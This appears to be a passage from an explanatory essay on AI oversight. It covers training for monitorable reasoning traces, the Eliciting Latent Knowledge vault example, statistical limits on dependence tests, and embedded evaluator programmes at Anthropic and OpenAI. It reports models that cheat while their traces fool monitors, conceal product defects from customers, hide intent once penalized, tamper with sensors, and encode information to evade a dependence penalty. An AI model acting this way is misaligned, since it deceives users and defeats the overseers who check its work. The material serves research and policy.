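*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turns the reward into a separate training stage that a developer could add after the others. This stage doesn't reward success on the task or a monitor's verdict. It concentrates on the least informative traces, and a penalty limits how much the model can change the output that follows a given trace. Without the penalty, a model could raise mutual information by giving old phrases new private meanings.

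Suppose a model often cheats on programming tasks and its traces do not show it. Training can make those traces more informative in two ways. In **revelation**, the model keeps cheating, but its traces now describe the strategy. In **replacement**, the model writes traces of ordinary problem-solving instead, followed by correct programs. Both make the output easier to predict from the trace, and the reward does not favour either.

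The researchers applied this stage to a model that had learned to cheat on the programming tasks while its traces satisfied a monitor.

| | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Share of cheating that the monitor caught | Share of other programs that it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
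| After, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Unlike accuracy, this table separates detection from the rate of cheating. With the penalty, the number of programs that cheated without being caught fell from about 85 in 100 to 17. Most of the improvement came from replacement, since the model cheated far less often. Some came from revelation, since the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining cheating, though it still missed more than half. Without the penalty, there was less cheating, but many programs were wrong, and the monitor flagged a fifth of the programs that did not cheat.

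In a further test that confirmed the replacement, the researchers had the original model write programs from the retrained model's traces. It solved 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. The retrained model solved 48.2% from the same new traces. The original model could therefore already write correct programs when given a suitable trace, and retraining mainly changed which traces came first. Changing only the trace nearly quadrupled the original model's success rate, which also shows that traces have a causal effect on the programs it writes.

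Both effects appeared in a customer service model that had learned from its training documents to conceal product defects. The new stage reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases where a defect existed, and a monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%.

A developer who wants to prevent harm may prefer to replace a model with a retrained one, because the bad behaviour goes away. But this does little for accountability, because someone already harmed by the earlier version still needs to know why that version produced its output. The retrained model's traces describe a different process, so they cannot fill gaps in the old ones.

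Another experiment concerned a model trained to write shorter traces to reduce computing costs. After 200 steps of this training, GPT-OSS-120B's traces scored lower for coverage and legibility on a set of hard science questions. The new stage recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

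The researchers also measured how often a trace contained a passage that moved the answer. They cut traces off at successive points, had the model finish each one 32 times, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On the same science questions, 41.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces contained such a passage. After the new stage, the figure was between 43% and 46%, an increase well within the margin of error. For more than half of the questions, no single passage had a clear effect of that size. Either the answer was largely settled before the reasoning began, or it emerged through many small steps that the test could not detect, and a reader of the trace would struggle to tell which.

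All of this evidence comes from fairly small models or from models that researchers had altered for the experiments. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger systems.

### When a task needs written reasoning

Hints are a hard test for traces because following one takes no reasoning. A model that reads that the answer is C can answer C without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that traces are more trustworthy when the task requires them. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, a monitor can read those steps. On this view, the low rates in the hint experiments are weak evidence of whether a trace would reveal a long, complicated plan to do harm, because a model would have to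 work out such a plan in writing.

The argument is persuasive for the steps the task requires, but the required trace can still be uninformative about the property of interest, as with the ten variable names. Anwar and colleagues accept that necessary reasoning guarantees some dependence between trace and output, but object that it does not guarantee that the trace helps the monitor. For example, a model might need to write out the design of a program but be able to take a shortcut at the end without writing about it.

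In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning traces looked like when asked to. This was encouraging because it suggested that they might also be bad at hiding their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their traces, but more reasoning and more training after the initial stage made models worse at it.

By the end of the year the outlook had worsened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before their release. The institute found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

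OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links part of this trend to pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better after that stage also reason better without a written trace. OpenAI therefore expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This also narrows the protection Emmons and colleagues describe, because a later model may not need written steps for a problem that an earlier model could solve only in writing.

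## Errors of each standard when the model is more capable than its overseers

If a model can work something out without writing it down, its overseers have to judge its results or ask it questions. Neither method is reliable when the model's plans are too complicated for people to follow. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an imaginary vault that guards a diamond.

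### The guarded diamond

An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these forecasts and rate how good the outcome looks. The developers train another model to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast would get a high rating.

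People can't follow most of the sequences, so they judge them only by the footage. One sequence might stop a thief. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a picture of a diamond, and the footage would look just as good.

A more thorough search is more likely to select a sequence of actions that tampers with the camera. Suppose one sequence in a million does this and produces perfect footage, while real protection gets slightly lower ratings because a steel door sometimes blocks the view. A system that tries a thousand sequences has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that tampers. A system that tries ten million will find about ten, and will choose one of them because its footage gets the best rating.

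Under the recognizability standard, an investigator who watched the footage would clear the system. But if the predictor forecasts that the screen will show a diamond because somebody will tamper with the camera, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge and ask how to train a system to report it.

The obvious method is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers can train it on simple cases, where a weaker system chose the actions and people can tell what happened. They then hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge. Two quite different reporters could come out of this training:

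- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

If people label all 10,000 training questions correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both match every label. If people make 50 mistakes, the simulator still matches every label but the translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. The choice between them matters only after a theft that nobody can see, when the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

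Christiano and colleagues argue that a good score on questions people can check does not show whether developers have a human simulator or a reporter that translates what the predictor knows. They do not claim that training will always produce a human simulator. The predictor already has the information, so translating it may be the easiest way to answer.

One reply is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they dislike the idea that people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. *some hacky elk ideas* suggests withholding some kinds of sensor data, which works best if faking the withheld data takes quite different work from faking the rest. The post notes that a difficulty remains because every reading may look normal after the tampering. Some earlier readings led the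 predictor to expect the tampering, but people don't know which ones to look for.

Another objection is that the argument assumes a predictor with a tidy map of causes and effects, whereas real networks are messy. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that fails in a simple, possible case is not safe to rely on, and they expect messiness to make honest reporting harder. This standard is demanding, and a method that usually works might be good enough for ordinary questions. Such a method is less reassuring when a system is searching for plans that get high ratings, because the search will tend to find the cases where the method fails.

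In 2021 the three authors hoped for significant progress within a year. Researchers have since made some progress on easier versions of the problem. Probes can read many properties from a network's activations, and comparing weights revealed the hidden preferences of most models that had learned them from number sequences. The researchers in those experiments knew the right answers and could check their methods against them. A probe for tampering that is trained only on cases people can judge may learn to detect what looks like tampering to a person, rather than tampering itself. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach is still some version of asking the model what it thinks, and there is no surefire way to find out what a trained system believes.

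### What a million samples can guarantee

Dependence tests avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to recognize the influence. But an investigator who sees only samples can guarantee little about how strong a dependence is.

Suppose the investigator has N pairs, each consisting of a source and an output, and wants a figure that the mutual information almost certainly equals or exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider every method whose figure is valid at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution behind the data. They prove that, with at least 50 samples, such a method will at least 96% of the time report no more than

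2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples, the ceiling is 32.6 nats (about 47 bits), even if the true figure is many hundreds of bits. Doubling the number of samples raises the ceiling by only 2 bits.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. A million random draws from 70 trillion equally likely texts have less than a 1% chance of including the same text twice. An investigator who sees a million different texts therefore can't tell whether there are 70 trillion possible texts or a practically unlimited number. A guaranteed figure for mutual information has to be valid in both cases. With 70 trillion texts, mutual information can't exceed 46 bits, because that is the uncertainty about which text will appear.

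*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a lower ceiling of ln N nats, or about 20 bits for a million samples. This ceiling comes from a related theorem about the divergence between two distributions, and it applies when the investigator compares real pairs with pairs matched at random. Guaranteeing 100 bits this way would take about 10³⁰ samples.

These theorems limit how much dependence an investigator can guarantee, but a small amount, such as the single bit from the secret coin, can still be easy to detect. The limit matters more when a court or royalty fund wants to divide responsibility, because an investigator who has only samples cannot guarantee that one source contributed 500 bits and another only 50.

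Tests can also miss rare behaviour. McAllester and Stratos use the fact that an event with a probability of one in N has at least a 25% chance of never appearing in N samples, and about a 37% chance when N is large. A model that does something dangerous once in a million runs could easily pass a million test runs, even if it behaved the same way in tests as in use.

Access to the model removes much of the problem. Anyone who can read the probabilities from two models, one trained with a work and one without it, can calculate the work's influence on a particular output without sampling.

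McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimate of mutual information without a guarantee. They train one model to predict the output alone and another to predict it from the source, then subtract the second model's average surprise from the first's. Both averages tend to be too high because no model predicts perfectly, so the difference can be too high or too low. If the true averages are 300 and 180 bits, the mutual information is 120 bits. Overestimating them by 20 and 5 bits gives 135, while errors of 5 and 20 give 105. The estimate may be accurate enough for research, but a defendant could reasonably object to damages based on it.

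### Ten works in a million

False alarms can be an even bigger problem for influence tests than for distillation tests, because very few of the works in a training set may have mattered. Suppose ten works out of a million shaped an output in a way that matters. A test detects 90% of such works and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will find nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 works that didn't matter. If further tests have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, requiring a work to fail all of them gives these results:

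| Tests that flag the work | Works that mattered | Other works | Chance that a flagged work mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Real tests rarely make independent mistakes. Two influence methods that both favour short fragments, for example, will flag many of the same irrelevant texts.

A text search can help by picking candidates for the test, as Anders and colleagues propose. If the search narrows the million works to a thousand that include eight of the ten that mattered, a single test will flag about seven works that mattered and ten that did not. The chance that a flagged work mattered rises from 0.09% to 42%, although the search misses two of the ten. Likeness cannot replace the test because it has high false attribution rates for image generators with large training sets.

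### When a measure becomes a training target

Both standards become less reliable if developers train a model to satisfy them. In the vault example, the system is trained to get human approval of the footage, so it benefits from any plan that makes the footage look better. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalizing visible bad intentions in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide them and keep misbehaving.

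A measure of dependence can fail in much the same way. Suppose the developer of the letter-writing program with the secret coin wants the letters to reveal nothing about the toss, and penalizes every word whose choice correlates with it. The program could learn to choose between "begin" and "start" at random, then choose between "big" and "large" later in the letter according to this rule:

| First word | Second word after heads | Second word after tails |
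|---|---|---|
| begin | big | large |
| start | large | big |

Each word on its own now carries zero bits about the coin, so the penalty disappears, even though the two words together still carry the full bit. The developer could check pairs, but the program could then spread the information over three words. A letter with 40 such choices has about a trillion combinations to check.

Rewarding dependence is also risky, because a model can learn to give familiar phrases private meanings. The training that made reasoning traces more informative needed a penalty to prevent this.

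A developer can protect a measure by never training on it, much as the vault's owners might withhold some sensor data, and by never using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing a withheld test. A developer who keeps producing flawed versions until one passes has a 64% chance of getting a pass within 20 attempts, even without training on the test.

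### Rules that combine the standards

One way to combine the standards is to open an inquiry when there is evidence of dependence, but require recognizability for a sanction. In the vault, a sign that the forecast footage depends on tampering would be enough to send a guard to look at the diamond. Nobody would punish the developer unless the guard found it missing. This approach suits tests with many false alarms if the inquiry takes few resources and does little harm to those who turn out to be innocent.

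A model can pick up a trait by training on number sequences generated by another model, called the teacher. The recognizability standard would fail in such cases if people had to recognize the influence in the numbers themselves. It works better if they only have to understand the evidence. A judge who can't see a dangerous preference in a list of numbers can still understand that a model trained on those numbers behaves differently from one trained on a harmless teacher's numbers. An expert would still have to explain why the comparison was fair.

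Alternatively, courts could presume influence from likeness unless the developer proves independence. American copyright law already treats likeness, together with access to the original, as evidence of copying. A presumption would go further by shifting the burden of proof to the developer, who has the training data and can afford the tests. An author would need to show only the output and the original work.

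Much would depend on what counts as proof of independence. The rule should require the removal of every known version of a work, since a remaining copy can hide the work's influence. Developers could also face many weak claims based on common styles and stock phrases unless the rule requires a distinctive likeness. The presumption never arises when an influence leaves no likeness.

The standard of proof can also vary with the consequence. Let p be the probability that a source mattered, F the cost of acting against a source that did not, and M the cost of sparing one that did. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

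p > F / (F + M)

When the aim is repair, a wrong deletion may do little harm because the developer can test the model again afterwards. If keeping a harmful document is 99 times as bad as deleting a harmless one, deletion is justified once the probability that the document is harmful exceeds 1%. If wrongly blaming a supplier is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go, blame requires a probability of guilt above 95%. In the example of ten works in a million, one test justifies neither deletion nor blame. Two independent tests justify deleting the flagged works, but even three don't justify blame.

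Payment raises a different problem because a fund has to divide a fixed sum. After one test, an equal split of $1 million among the flagged works would leave about $900 for the nine that mattered to share. After three tests, the remaining works that mattered would share about $880,000, but on average nearly three of the original ten would get nothing. A fund might accept such mistakes if they balance out over many outputs, but they won't for authors whose work the tests consistently miss.

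These rules place different demands on the evidence, but all of them use dependence tests. Someone has to be able to run those tests.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

A member of the public can usually collect little more than a commercial model's outputs. Influence functions require the weights and training data, and a removal test may require retraining the model. Even reproducing someone else's test may require the weights, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

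Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot observe by questioning a model.

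In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes reports that METR's access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

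METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report the following month on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, illustrates the difficulty. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

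OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. By comparing saved versions, an assessor can check whether a behaviour appeared before or after a particular stage of training, but that alone won't identify the cause within the stage.

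METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's questions include whether training encourages subversion and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

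OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz quotes both conditions). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has narrower access. From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning traces. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but it will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, so it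 could learn of an alarming result about an unreleased model that Transluce could not make public.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx said such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

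The criticism matters for both standards. An investigator can use private messages and conversations to choose which of millions of possible dependencies to test, which reduces the base-rate problem. They may also explain a result that would otherwise be only a number. But an assessor who can't publish the evidence asks readers to accept a conclusion they can neither recognize for themselves nor reproduce.

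These evaluators are investigating model safety. Their access does not help a songwriter who suspects copying or a customer who wants to challenge a refusal. Those people would have to get the evidence through a court or regulator. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
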